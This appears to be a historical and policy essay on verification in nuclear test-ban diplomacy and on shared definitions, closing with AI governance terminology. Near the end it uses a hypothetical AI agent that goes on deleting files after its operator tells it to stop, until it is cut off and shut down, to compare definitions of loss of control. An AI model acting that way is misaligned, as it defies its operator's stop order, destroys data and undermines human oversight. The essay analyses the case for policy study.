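According to Jacobson and Stein, the dispute over whether politics or science should set the yearly quota of on-site inspections was mainly about the size of the quota, because the West expected the new seismic data to justify a higher number. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons and had the strongest doubts about a ban, also had an institutional reason to call the matter technical, since its views would then take precedence over those of other departments.

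| Date | American position on inspections in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1959 | No figure | Three a year, mentioned informally |
| 1960 | 30 per cent of unidentified events, about 20 a year (February) | Three a year, proposed formally (July) |
| March 1961 | 20 a year | Three a year |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 a year | Two or three a year |

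The American offer of 1960 covered only events of magnitude 4.75 or more. If 20 inspections were 30 per cent of the unidentified events, there were about 67 such events a year. By August 1962 better earthquake records had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 15. Thirty per cent of that is three to five inspections, close to what the Soviet Union had offered two years earlier. The comparison is inexact, because the Americans had by then dropped the magnitude threshold and smaller events would also have counted. Still, if the quota had followed from the science, the two sides should have been near agreement.

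The number of inspections the United States sought fell as the data improved, so the science had some effect. The Soviet position went from three inspections to none and back to two or three for no seismological reason.

Inspections might also have achieved less than either side assumed. Swedish scientists doubted that inspectors would often find radioactive debris, and American scientists increasingly agreed. Even finding the right place was difficult. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3 kt explosion called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico. Seismologists who calculated its position from the recorded waves were so far off that the explosion lay outside the 200 square kilometres inspectors could have searched under a Soviet proposal. The explosion was about 350 metres deep, but they estimated about 130 km, a depth at which the same proposal would have ruled out an inspection.

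### The treaty of 1963

In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow. They tried for a few days to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests, then settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty provided for no inspections, control posts or international organisation, so each government would rely on its own instruments to detect violations.

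Underground tests remained legal. The year before, a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, had estimated that the system then proposed for a comprehensive ban could detect explosions as small as 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff, the volcanic rock of the Nevada test site, and 10 to 20 kt in loose sediment. Nitze told senators that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design below those limits. This kind of estimate brings experts closer to judging whether verification is adequate, because it addresses what a country could learn from tests it could hide. But senators still had to decide how much Soviet learning they could tolerate, and what American weapon designers would lose under the same ban.

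Historians disagree about why the ban was only partial. Richards and Zavales attribute this in large part to the belief that seismology was not good enough. Jacobson and Stein partly agree with Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who blamed political and military conservatism on both sides. They doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even if the Soviet Union had accepted the American terms. The inspection talks support Wiesner's view, since the gap between the two sides remained after the estimates improved. However, the inflated estimates of 1959 had helped to set the American demand for inspections so high.

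The Senate approved the partial treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support conditional on an extensive programme of underground testing. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### How a lawful Soviet test could look like a violation

In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a different compromise. The United States proposed banning only underground tests of magnitude 4.75 or more, and the Soviet Union accepted on condition that both sides also refrained from smaller tests for a time. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to a yield of about 20 kt everywhere, but it actually corresponded to 10 kt in Nevada and 2.5 kt at the main Soviet site. The negotiators would have unknowingly agreed to a yield limit four times stricter for the Soviet Union.

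The Gnome nuclear test gave American scientists their first clear warning that yield alone does not determine the strength of a seismic signal. Gnome had a smaller yield than the 5 kt Logan explosion but produced considerably larger signals. The strength of the signal at a distant station also depends on the rock around the bomb and the rock along the path of the waves.

The mistake returned in reverse after 1974, when the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. This treaty limited underground weapons tests to 150 kt, so the limit was now a yield, which seismologists had to infer from a magnitude. Suppose that the Soviet Union set off exactly 150 kt at Balapan, part of its test site in Kazakhstan:

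- Magnitude at Balapan: 4.45 + 0.75 log 150 = 6.08
- Yield according to the Nevada formula: log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, so *Y* is about 470 kt

If an analyst applied the Nevada formula directly to a Soviet test at the legal limit, the estimated yield would be more than three times the limit. The same explosion in Nevada would have a magnitude of 5.68, so the analyst has to subtract 0.4 from the Soviet magnitude first. Subtracting 0.2 would still put the estimate over the limit, at about 260 kt. An error of 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about a third.

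American analysts in the 1980s knew they had to make a correction, and their official estimates were well below 470 kt. The dispute was about how large the correction should be. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, but acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous. Seismologists outside the government, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, argued that the right correction put the largest Soviet tests close to 150 kt. Expert reviewers inside the government also favoured a larger correction, and in 1986 the CIA lowered its estimates. The administration still repeated the accusation the next year. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the 150 kt limit.

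The two governments then let each other measure a test directly. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists took measurements at an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened gave an estimate of the yield that did not depend on distant seismographs. Scientists then compared this yield with the magnitude recorded around the world, and the comparison supported the larger correction.

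The experiment also served a political purpose. The Reagan administration considered seismic estimates too uncertain for the treaty and wanted the right to measure large Soviet tests at the test site. A new protocol in 1990 granted that right, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. Better seismology had made the accusation much harder to sustain, but the United States ratified the treaty only after obtaining this access.

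### "Adequate" and "effective" in Washington

American officials had meanwhile tried to define how much verification was enough. In 1979 Harold Brown, who had calculated the 650-station network in Geneva and was now secretary of defence, defended a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons before the Senate. He called verification adequate if the United States could identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond. The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective", which it presented as a stricter standard. In 1988 Nitze, by then an adviser on arms control, said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit.

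The two definitions are nearly the same. Both are more useful than a demand for certainty, because they focus on what a country would gain by cheating. But neither specifies a yield, a probability or a number of days, so two people can accept either definition and the seismic estimates and still disagree about whether a secret 1 kt test is militarily significant.

Senators disagreed in this way over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. On 13 October 1999 they rejected it by 51 votes to 48, well short of the two-thirds majority needed for approval. Many opponents feared hidden tests, but they also doubted that the United States could keep its own weapons reliable without testing, a concern that even perfect monitoring would not have resolved.

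A National Academies committee reexamined the technical questions in 2002. It found that the treaty's network, once complete, could detect and identify explosions as small as 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It judged that a country could not confidently hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, even if it tried to conceal it. In 2012 a second committee considered what a country could learn from tests of different sizes. It concluded that no country could be confident in a new, modern thermonuclear weapon without tests of several kilotons, which American and international monitoring would probably detect despite attempts at concealment.

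These findings answer the main fear about cheating better than anything the Senate had in 1999. Yet a senator could accept both findings and still vote against the treaty, believing that even very small tests might help a rival or that the United States might one day need to test again. Neither committee advised the Senate on whether to ratify.

The Senate has not voted on the treaty since. In 2026 it is still not in force, because all 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

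## Joint measurement before negotiations: the Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but most of its monitoring system is already running. Seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996, worked out the system's basic design and tested it twice before multilateral negotiations on the treaty opened in 1994.

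### A group that could not judge adequacy

In July 1973 seismologists from several countries presented national papers on detecting underground tests at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament. In *The GSE Story* (2025), Console, an Italian seismologist who took part, recalls that Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelson, two young researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, concluded that occasional meetings like this would achieve nothing concrete. They wanted a continuing group with a clear political mandate.

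Sweden formally proposed a group of scientific experts on 22 April 1976. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) shows that governments still disagreed widely about what seismology could do. The British delegate argued that nobody could tell a weak enough explosion from an earthquake, and that in certain circumstances a 50 kt test might go unrecognized. The American delegate thought a ban would need some on-site inspections. Other delegations had maintained that any test small enough to hide would have no military significance.

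They could all support the Swedish group because its terms of reference left out the question that divided them. The experts would specify a monitoring system and estimate what it could detect and identify, but they would not "assess the adequacy" of the system for verifying a ban. A government could send experts without accepting that the system was adequate. The United States insisted on this restriction and also wanted the group to study only seismology. Governments had now written into the mandate the separation between estimates and judgements of adequacy that Eisenhower's advisers had struggled to maintain.

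The conference created the group on 22 July 1976 and gave it no power to negotiate. Dahlman, who later became its chairman, writes that the group was limited to seismology for political reasons (Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*).

Governments appointed the members. Console's list of participants shows Romania as the only Soviet ally at the first session, in August 1976, and the Soviet Union did not take part. By the summer of 1977, experts from the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had joined. The group's third report, which went to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), lists 30 participating states, among them India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, with China as an observer.

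The members met for about four weeks a year, and hundreds of people worked for them in their home countries. They could practice on earthquakes without a treaty or even a nuclear test, because earthquakes occur every day and send waves through the same rock to the same instruments as a test would. A government that shares its earthquake records also reveals little about its weapons.

The group worked by consensus. In a confidential report for the Canadian government, Basham (1977) noted that members had agreed on first drafts of the remaining chapters of their first report by August 1977. The 1984 report went through three drafts and drew on more than 200 national papers. Members agreed on the whole of the main text and put summaries of national studies in appendices, which represented only the views of the countries concerned. The 1959 scientists had also used national annexes, but they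 put almost everything important in them. The later group had an easier task because nobody asked it how many earthquakes would look suspicious or how many inspections should follow.

### Stations, data exchange and data centres

The group presented its design in March 1978. More than 50 seismological stations around the world would record events, the countries that ran them would exchange the data, and international data centres would process the results for every participating government. The stations already existed or were planned for other reasons, unlike the 160 to 170 land posts of the 1958 plan.

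Stations would supply data at two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements that an analyst read off the seismogram, such as the wave's arrival time, amplitude and main frequency. The 1978 design called for 8 measurements of a weak event and 52 of a strong one. Each station would typically report ten or more events a day. Level II was the full waveform, a detailed record of how the ground moved. A government could request it through a data centre when an event looked interesting.

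The group divided the data this way largely because communications were slow at the time. Level I reports travelled by telex, at about 80 bits a second, over the network that weather services use to exchange observations. A station recording ground motion in three directions, 20 times a second, with 16 bits per reading, would produce 960 bits a second, twelve times what the telex line could carry.

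But Level I data were harder to check. Experts elsewhere can repeat a measurement if they have the waveform. If a country sends only a list of numbers, they have to trust the analyst who read the seismogram, and scientists had quarrelled over such readings in 1959.

The group also found gaps that it could not fill on its own. Most good stations were in the northern hemisphere in 1978 and still were in 1984. Members recommended new stations in Africa and South America and took an interest in ocean-floor seismographs. They also agreed that someone would have to run a global network to establish how well it would perform, because calculations could not.

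### The three trials

| Trial | Participation | Data | International centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Mainly Level I | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Level I and waveforms | The same three and Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request | One, in Arlington, near Washington |

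In the first trial, countries sent their measurements over the weather network, and three experimental centres in the United States, the Soviet Union and neutral Sweden analysed them. Dividing the work this way presumably made the results easier for both rivals to accept. The group then moved towards exchanging waveforms as well, and by 1987 it had a plan for several data centres to work together.

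Members tested this plan in 1991. Satellite and other fast links now carried waveforms, about 3.1 megabytes a day by Console's figures, and the centres' computers exchanged data directly. According to Dahlman, the group then replaced the four centres with one and divided the network into about 50 primary stations, which would send digital data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations, which would supply data when asked. With continuous waveforms, analysts at the centre could look for events themselves instead of relying on what each country chose to report.

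The third trial began full operation in January 1995. The group had planned for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, but a year later it had 42 and 85, in 45 countries. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute whose director was the group's scientific secretary, reported in its 1996 review *Monitoring a CTBT* that finding participants was harder and took much longer than expected, and that some countries joined only with money or technical help from others.

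The trial still showed that a single centre could handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. Analysts there eventually published reviewed data on 99,212 events, more than 50 a day. NORSAR reports that where the network had enough stations, it detected and located events about as well as theory predicted for a 90 per cent confidence level. Elsewhere the theory remained untested. The group also wanted to locate events on land to within an area of 1,000 square kilometres, a circle about 18 km in radius, but this required much more calibration.

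### How the trial became the treaty's monitoring system

The trial and the negotiations overlapped. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994) covered seismic monitoring and the upcoming trial. The group sent it to the negotiating committee in March 1994, soon after the talks opened. By January 1996, most of the primary stations that negotiators proposed for the treaty were already taking part in the trial. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty that September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

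The treaty's network, the International Monitoring System, supplements seismographs with underwater microphones, detectors of very low-pitched sound in the air, and detectors of radioactive material. The Arlington centre kept running until early 2000, while the treaty's preparatory organisation, known as the CTBTO, built up its own centre in Vienna and took over the software. Many people moved to the CTBTO too. According to the CTBTO, Dahlman chaired its working group on verification from 1996 to 2006.

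By late 2021 the organisation had certified 303 of the system's 337 facilities. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty also keeps the old separation between measuring and judging. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna point out in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the staff in Vienna supply data, but each member state has to decide for itself whether an event was a violation.

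### Did the group matter, or did the Cold War simply end?

Dahlman attributes the group's success to its formal link to a political body, its long mandate, its stable leadership and the money governments invested. These reasons are worth checking against the record, because he chaired the group for thirteen years and most of the detailed accounts come from other members.

Because the group belonged to an intergovernmental conference, governments found it easier to commit experts and pay for equipment, and the World Meteorological Organization let it use the weather network. Belonging to the conference also confined the group to seismology.

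The mandate was less secure than it looks in hindsight. The conference first asked for a single report, then renewed the group's mandate in 1978 and again in 1979. Only the third mandate gave members several years to work without interruption. The group had two chairmen in twenty years, Ulf Ericsson until his death in 1982 and then Dahlman. Frode Ringdal was scientific secretary throughout. This continuity probably helped, but there was no similar group with rotating chairmen to compare it with.

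Governments did invest in seismic monitoring, though not always because of the group. In 1968, eight years before the group existed, the United States agreed to pay for a large array of seismographs in Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers who compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War found that it had picked up every test. The group could use the results of this spending, which the superpower rivalry had already justified.

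The rival explanation is that the end of the Cold War produced the treaty and the group merely happened to be ready. This seems to explain when the negotiations began. The group had its basic design in 1978 and ran its first global trial in 1984, yet the conference did not start negotiating until 1994. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held separate test-ban talks from 1977 to 1980, which failed while the group was at work. Even Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators exploited a "window of political opportunity".

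Politics also affected the technical work. In August 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data. Ringdal and colleagues describe a new atmosphere in the group in those years. Better communications made exchanging this waveform data practical, but they do not explain why the Soviet Union wanted to do it. The Soviet Union of 1984 would also have been very unlikely to accept a single data centre a few kilometres from the Pentagon.

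The end of the Cold War doesn't explain why the negotiators had a tested network to write into the treaty. The best evidence comes from the three technologies the group was not allowed to study. All three entered the treaty, so a technology did not need twenty years of joint preparation to be included, but they were less ready than seismic monitoring. In 1996, NORSAR considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four and gave the group much of the credit. Dahlman recalls that low-pitched sound monitoring and the detection of radioactive noble gases were at an early stage when states negotiated the treaty.

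This comparison is imperfect. Seismology had also received far more money since 1960, which would have put it ahead even without the group. On the other hand, the planners of the other three networks could copy the seismic one, so the group may have helped them as well.

The timing of the third trial is more informative. Members were discussing it at a workshop in Sicily in November 1993, before the negotiations opened, and they had a global network running fourteen months later. A group that first met in 1994 could hardly have built one by then. Political decisions therefore seem to have determined whether and when there would be a treaty, while the group's work affected what the treaty contained and how soon its monitoring could start. Despite good monitoring, the treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, although it had 179 parties by September 2026, according to The Korea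 Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

Some admirers also credit the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) exaggerates when it calls the group the only ongoing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, since the same conference was also discussing a ban on chemical weapons in 1976. It is hard to know whether the group did keep the idea of a test ban alive. A government that did not want a ban could also have cited the experts' unfinished work as a reason to wait.

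### Copying the model for nuclear disarmament

VERTIC, a research organisation in London, was exploring whether a group similar to the Group of Scientific Experts could study how to verify nuclear disarmament. It held workshops in Vienna and Pretoria in April 2017, where participants agreed that scientists could do useful preparatory work while political conditions were unfavourable. They also wanted the new group to get its mandate from the UN General Assembly, so that all states would have a stake in it.

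Nuclear disarmament verification is much harder to define than seismic monitoring. Inspectors might have to follow warheads, nuclear material, equipment and buildings through several stages of disarmament, and confirm that a weapon had been eliminated without learning how it worked. Britain and Norway had spent years working on ways to do this when warheads are dismantled. Scientists can stage exercises, but they have no equivalent of the daily earthquakes that the earlier group used for practice.

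Brazil and Norway took up the idea. At a June 2024 meeting, described in VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), their representatives presented the 1976 group as an inspiration but said the new group would develop technical approaches for whatever agreements might come later, rather than design a particular verification system.

Not everyone accepted that this work should come before negotiations. In 2025 Russia pointed out that an earlier UN group of governmental experts had failed to agree on whether developing verification methods in advance was worthwhile, or on whether to create the new group. In 1976 the United States and Britain doubted that the proposed monitoring would be good enough, but they supported the study.

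Despite Russia's objections, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for the group in autumn 2025 by 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). By October 2026 the UN had 21 experts in place, as PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire* (2026) reports, even though the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired. Their task of analysing possible approaches to verification is much looser than the 1976 instruction to specify a monitoring system.

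## Shared vocabulary and agreed definitions

Seismologists from 37 countries had to agree on how to measure a wave's arrival time and amplitude before they could pool their readings in 1984. Scientists need shared definitions like these to compare measurements, and diplomats need them to write obligations that a government cannot easily evade. But diplomats sometimes need a vague term so that two sides can start talks or sign a text while they still disagree.

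### Magnitude: comparing measurements

In 1959, American and Soviet seismologists could mean different things by "magnitude." Charles Richter of the California Institute of Technology had defined it only for local earthquakes. Extending it to distant earthquakes produced three scales, which Barth notes did not quite coincide and had no well-defined numerical relation. Riznichenko remarked that a seismologist who wanted low figures would probably choose the local scale over the newer "unified" one, and implied that the Americans had done so. Romney called this an "incredibly complicated distortion." Both sides cited the scale's inventors, Richter and Beno Gutenberg, in their own support.

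In 1956 Gutenberg and Richter had published a formula for converting local magnitude *L* to unified magnitude *m*:

*m* = 1.7 + 0.8*L* − 0.01*L*²

An earthquake of local magnitude 4.0 therefore has a unified magnitude of about 4.75. The formula describes an average, so it could be far off for any single earthquake.

When the United States proposed in February 1960 to ban underground tests of magnitude 4.75 or more, its negotiators specified the unified scale. If they had left the scale out, a government could have read the limit as a local magnitude, equivalent to about 5.3 on the unified scale. By the later formula for Nevada, that reading would have raised the largest permitted explosion there from roughly 10 kt to 47 kt.

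The Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 figure five weeks later, only three months after its seismologists had argued with the Americans over the scales. Negotiators could choose a scale even though the scientists had not agreed on how to use it.

### Submarine missiles: writing an obligation

A definition that works well in a treaty can look odd to an engineer. Officials and experts wrote the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) for the P5, the five countries that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). The glossary defines a submarine-launched ballistic missile, for example, as one "of a type, any one of which has been contained in, or launched from" a submarine. American and Russian negotiators had used almost the same words in their treaties on long-range weapons.

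Under this definition, if one submarine carries one missile of a given type, every missile of that type counts, including those stored on land. A government cannot avoid a limit by claiming that a particular missile has never been to sea, and inspectors do not have to trace each missile's history.

### "Discontinuance": leaving a disagreement open

The test-ban negotiations that opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958 were officially about the "discontinuance" of nuclear weapon tests. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet Union took this to mean cessation, while the West took it to mean suspension. The Western reading fit Eisenhower's offer to stop testing for one year and extend the halt if the talks went well. The delegates also argued for three weeks about the agenda, then went ahead without one.

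An ambiguous phrase had already helped bring about the Conference of Experts in the summer of 1958. That April, Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. The Soviet side understood the studies as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant that the studies would show whether a treaty was feasible. Khrushchev had rejected technical talks earlier that month because he considered a test ban a political matter. He accepted them eleven days after this letter, but might have refused again if its wording had been clearer.

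Richards and Zavales describe the misunderstanding as confusion, and there is no sign that anyone chose either phrase because it was ambiguous. But both governments wanted talks, and neither had much reason to clarify the difference. This caused problems in 1959, when Fedorov defended the experts' report as if a treaty had been certain from the start, while Fisk treated the feasibility of a treaty as an open question.

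### The American and Chinese scientists' glossary

By 2006, groups of American and Chinese scientists had been meeting for almost twenty years to discuss nuclear weapons. Even with interpreters, they often found that they understood the same term differently. They decided to write a glossary, which appeared in April 2008 as the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*.

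Both teams knew nuclear weapons at first hand. The American physicist Richard Garwin had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, and his Chinese counterpart, Hu Side, came from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They covered about 1,000 terms and sorted them by how much trouble they caused:

- For most terms, they gave only the English and Chinese equivalents.
- Where a term had one meaning in one language but several possible translations in the other, they wrote a common definition.
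- Where a term had several meanings even within one language, they listed the different interpretations.

The scientists could include politically difficult terms because they could record a disagreement without resolving it. Their index lists deterrence, strategic stability and no first use of nuclear weapons, along with "hegemonism" and "nuclear blackmail", which are more common in Chinese political writing. They left out classified material and did not define most terms, so readers will often find only a translation.

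There is limited evidence of how much people used the glossary. The Chinese publisher printed 2,000 copies, and the scientists also put it online. The National Academies credit it with leading to the five-power glossary. This is plausible, since China led that project too, but the Academies helped produce the earlier glossary.

### The five nuclear powers' glossary

The P5 governments set up their working group in 2011. It met in Beijing in 2012, 2013 and 2014 and agreed by consensus on 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The members stated in the foreword to their glossary that the definitions had no legal status and did not commit any country to a position. The *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) added 60 terms.

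The members agreed on some terms that had once divided their scientists, including decoupling, which they defined in 2015. Soviet scientists had disputed the effect of this large-cavity technique in 1959.

But consensus also kept out most terms about strategy. The 2015 section on "strategic policy" has one entry, nuclear parity. Neither edition has an entry for deterrence, strategic stability or no first use. In 2022 the members defined "positive security assurances", which are promises to help a country attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. They have not defined negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that lack them. China makes that promise unconditionally, while the others attach conditions.

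The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin thought the missing terms mattered most. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reports his example of an American warhead designed to penetrate underground targets. American officials saw no threat to China because they intended the warhead for North Korea. Chinese experts saw a "security challenge" because it made the use of nuclear weapons more likely, whatever the Americans intended. Even with an accurate translation, the two sides would still misunderstand each other.

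Even some of the technical entries do not match across languages. The English entry on spontaneous fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits without an outside trigger, describes the process as "otherwise the same" as fission caused by a neutron, while the Russian entry describes it as completely different. The entry on seismic monitoring refers to "shockwaves" from explosions in English but to aftershocks in Russian. These slips are unlikely to mislead a physicist, but a similar mismatch confused the 1959 dispute over seismographs.

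Before the work began, Reuters' *China to lead talks on nuclear definitions* (2012) called the glossary an "arcane but necessary step" towards wider disarmament talks. Those talks have not followed. The five governments submitted one edition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2015 and the other, as a working paper from the P5 (2021), to the next conference in 2022. Neither conference agreed on a final document. The United States and China held official talks on arms control in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan, not over a disagreement about terms.

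The working group met four times in 2019 and early 2020, when the five governments agreed on little else about nuclear weapons, and the meetings may have been more useful than the definitions.

### *Anquan*: safety or security?

In English, "safety" usually concerns accidents and "security" concerns attack, theft or deliberate misuse. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. The Chinese title of the 2008 glossary uses *he anquan* to mean "nuclear security". The five governments use the same phrase to mean "nuclear safety" and have a separate term, *he anbao*, for nuclear security. They are not consistent, though, since they use *anquan* for the "security" in "positive security assurances". The Russian word *bezopasnost* is similarly ambiguous, so the working group added the word "physical" to specify nuclear security.

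Chinese writers on AI generally use *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who proposes talks on AI *anquan* might mean an autonomous system that malfunctions, a cyberattack or the control of political content online. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a stronger focus on crime and national security. Using *anquan* to translate both names hides the change. Nuclear specialists have shown that a second Chinese word can solve this problem if people agree to use it.

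### Parallel American and Chinese AI glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

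The participants decided to write two glossaries, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese. Brookings published its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Growth has been slow partly because of the method. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk, but each wrote its own definitions for only nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

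One participant told China Daily that the "shared glossary" was a key outcome of the dialogue and gave both countries' experts a common framework. The glossary places two sets of definitions side by side, so "shared" overstates the agreement. This format avoids the main weakness of the five-power glossary, because neither side can keep a difficult term out by refusing to agree on its meaning, but it gives negotiators no agreed definition to put in a treaty.

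### What counts as loss of control?

The international bodies that assess AI and the governments that regulate it define the main terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 calls AI general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 needed a definition that would help determine which companies had legal duties. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. A powerful model that a company is still testing internally therefore fits the report's description but not the Act's.

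"Systemic risk" is more likely to cause confusion. In the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* it means broad harm to society from the spread of AI, such as job losses or dependence on a few companies. Under the EU AI Act it means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Loss of control is one of four systemic risks that companies must always assess if they follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the report classifies it under malfunctions.

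Applying the definitions of loss of control to a case reveals differences that are easy to miss in their wording. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, is deleting files. Its operator tells it to stop, but it continues. A minute later, the operator cuts off the agent's access to the computer and shuts the agent down.

| Source | Loss of control means | Is this a case of it? |
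|---|---|---|
| UN panel, 2026 | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | Arguably, until the shutdown |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No, because the operator had a way to regain control |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | The risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | It is evidence of the risk |

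Whether this incident counts as a loss of control under the UN panel's definition depends largely on the word "reliably". The operator stopped the agent, but only at the second attempt and by other means. That is a loss of control if "reliably" means that a stop instruction should always work, but not if it is enough for any method to work.

The EU AI Act's requirements also depend on factors largely unrelated to how the agent behaved. The duties concerning systemic risk fall on the company that provides the underlying model, which may not be the company that built the agent, and they apply only if the model is among the most advanced. Even then, the company must report a "serious incident" only when the consequences are grave, such as a death or serious damage to property.

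Three officials could therefore read the same log of events and disagree on whether it shows a loss of control, a warning sign, or neither. The UN panel had to address a real agent incident in a 2026 brief. Governments will need to count the same things before they can tell whether such incidents are becoming more common.

### Does agreement on terms have to come first?

Experts in the unofficial American and Chinese dialogue reached their best-known conclusion without needing a glossary. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published when the glossary was still only planned, they reported a common understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over that decision in November 2024, after the glossary had appeared.

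Official talks have also depended more on politics than on vocabulary. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that the two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after May 2024. The experts added terms to their glossaries during much of that time. In May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

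The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that even a treaty does not require agreed definitions. Its parties promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Negotiators were aware of the issue, because weapons scientists do experiments that release very small amounts of nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers disagreed early in the talks about whether to permit tiny explosions. In August 1995 the United States backed a ban with no such exception. The US government later told the Senate that a technical definition would have been unnecessary and probably problematic. Any definition that set a numerical threshold would have made explosions below it legal.

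This treaty is still not in force, but its negotiators took the wording from the 1963 treaty, which has been in force for more than sixty years without a definition either.

Leaving "nuclear test" undefined caused problems. In 2020 the US State Department reported that Russia had carried out experiments that produced a nuclear yield and so did not meet the American "zero-yield" standard. Russia denied breaking its commitments. Outsiders cannot easily check such small experiments with seismographs, and the five-power glossary does not help because it defines atmospheric, underwater and underground nuclear tests but not "nuclear test" itself.

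The ambiguity over what counts as a nuclear explosion affects only experiments close to zero yield, since nobody doubts that a 10 kt blast is one. Governments also discussed autonomous weapons for years without settling what the term covered. "Loss of control" is harder to leave undefined in an agreement, because an agent that ignores one instruction to stop counts as a loss of control under some existing definitions but not others.

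## Influence on governments: unofficial networks and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Experts from rival countries can agree with one another without changing what their governments do. They have influence when a government proposes or accepts something it otherwise would not have. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so historians have to rely on indirect evidence.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If the experts influenced policy, they should have held the idea before officials did, and policy should have changed soon after they had a chance to present it. A memorandum or the minutes of a meeting may show that the argument reached the government. Officials who took part in the decision are better witnesses than the experts, who have reason to remember their own part as important. If people who never met the experts came to the same view, the experts may not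 have been necessary.

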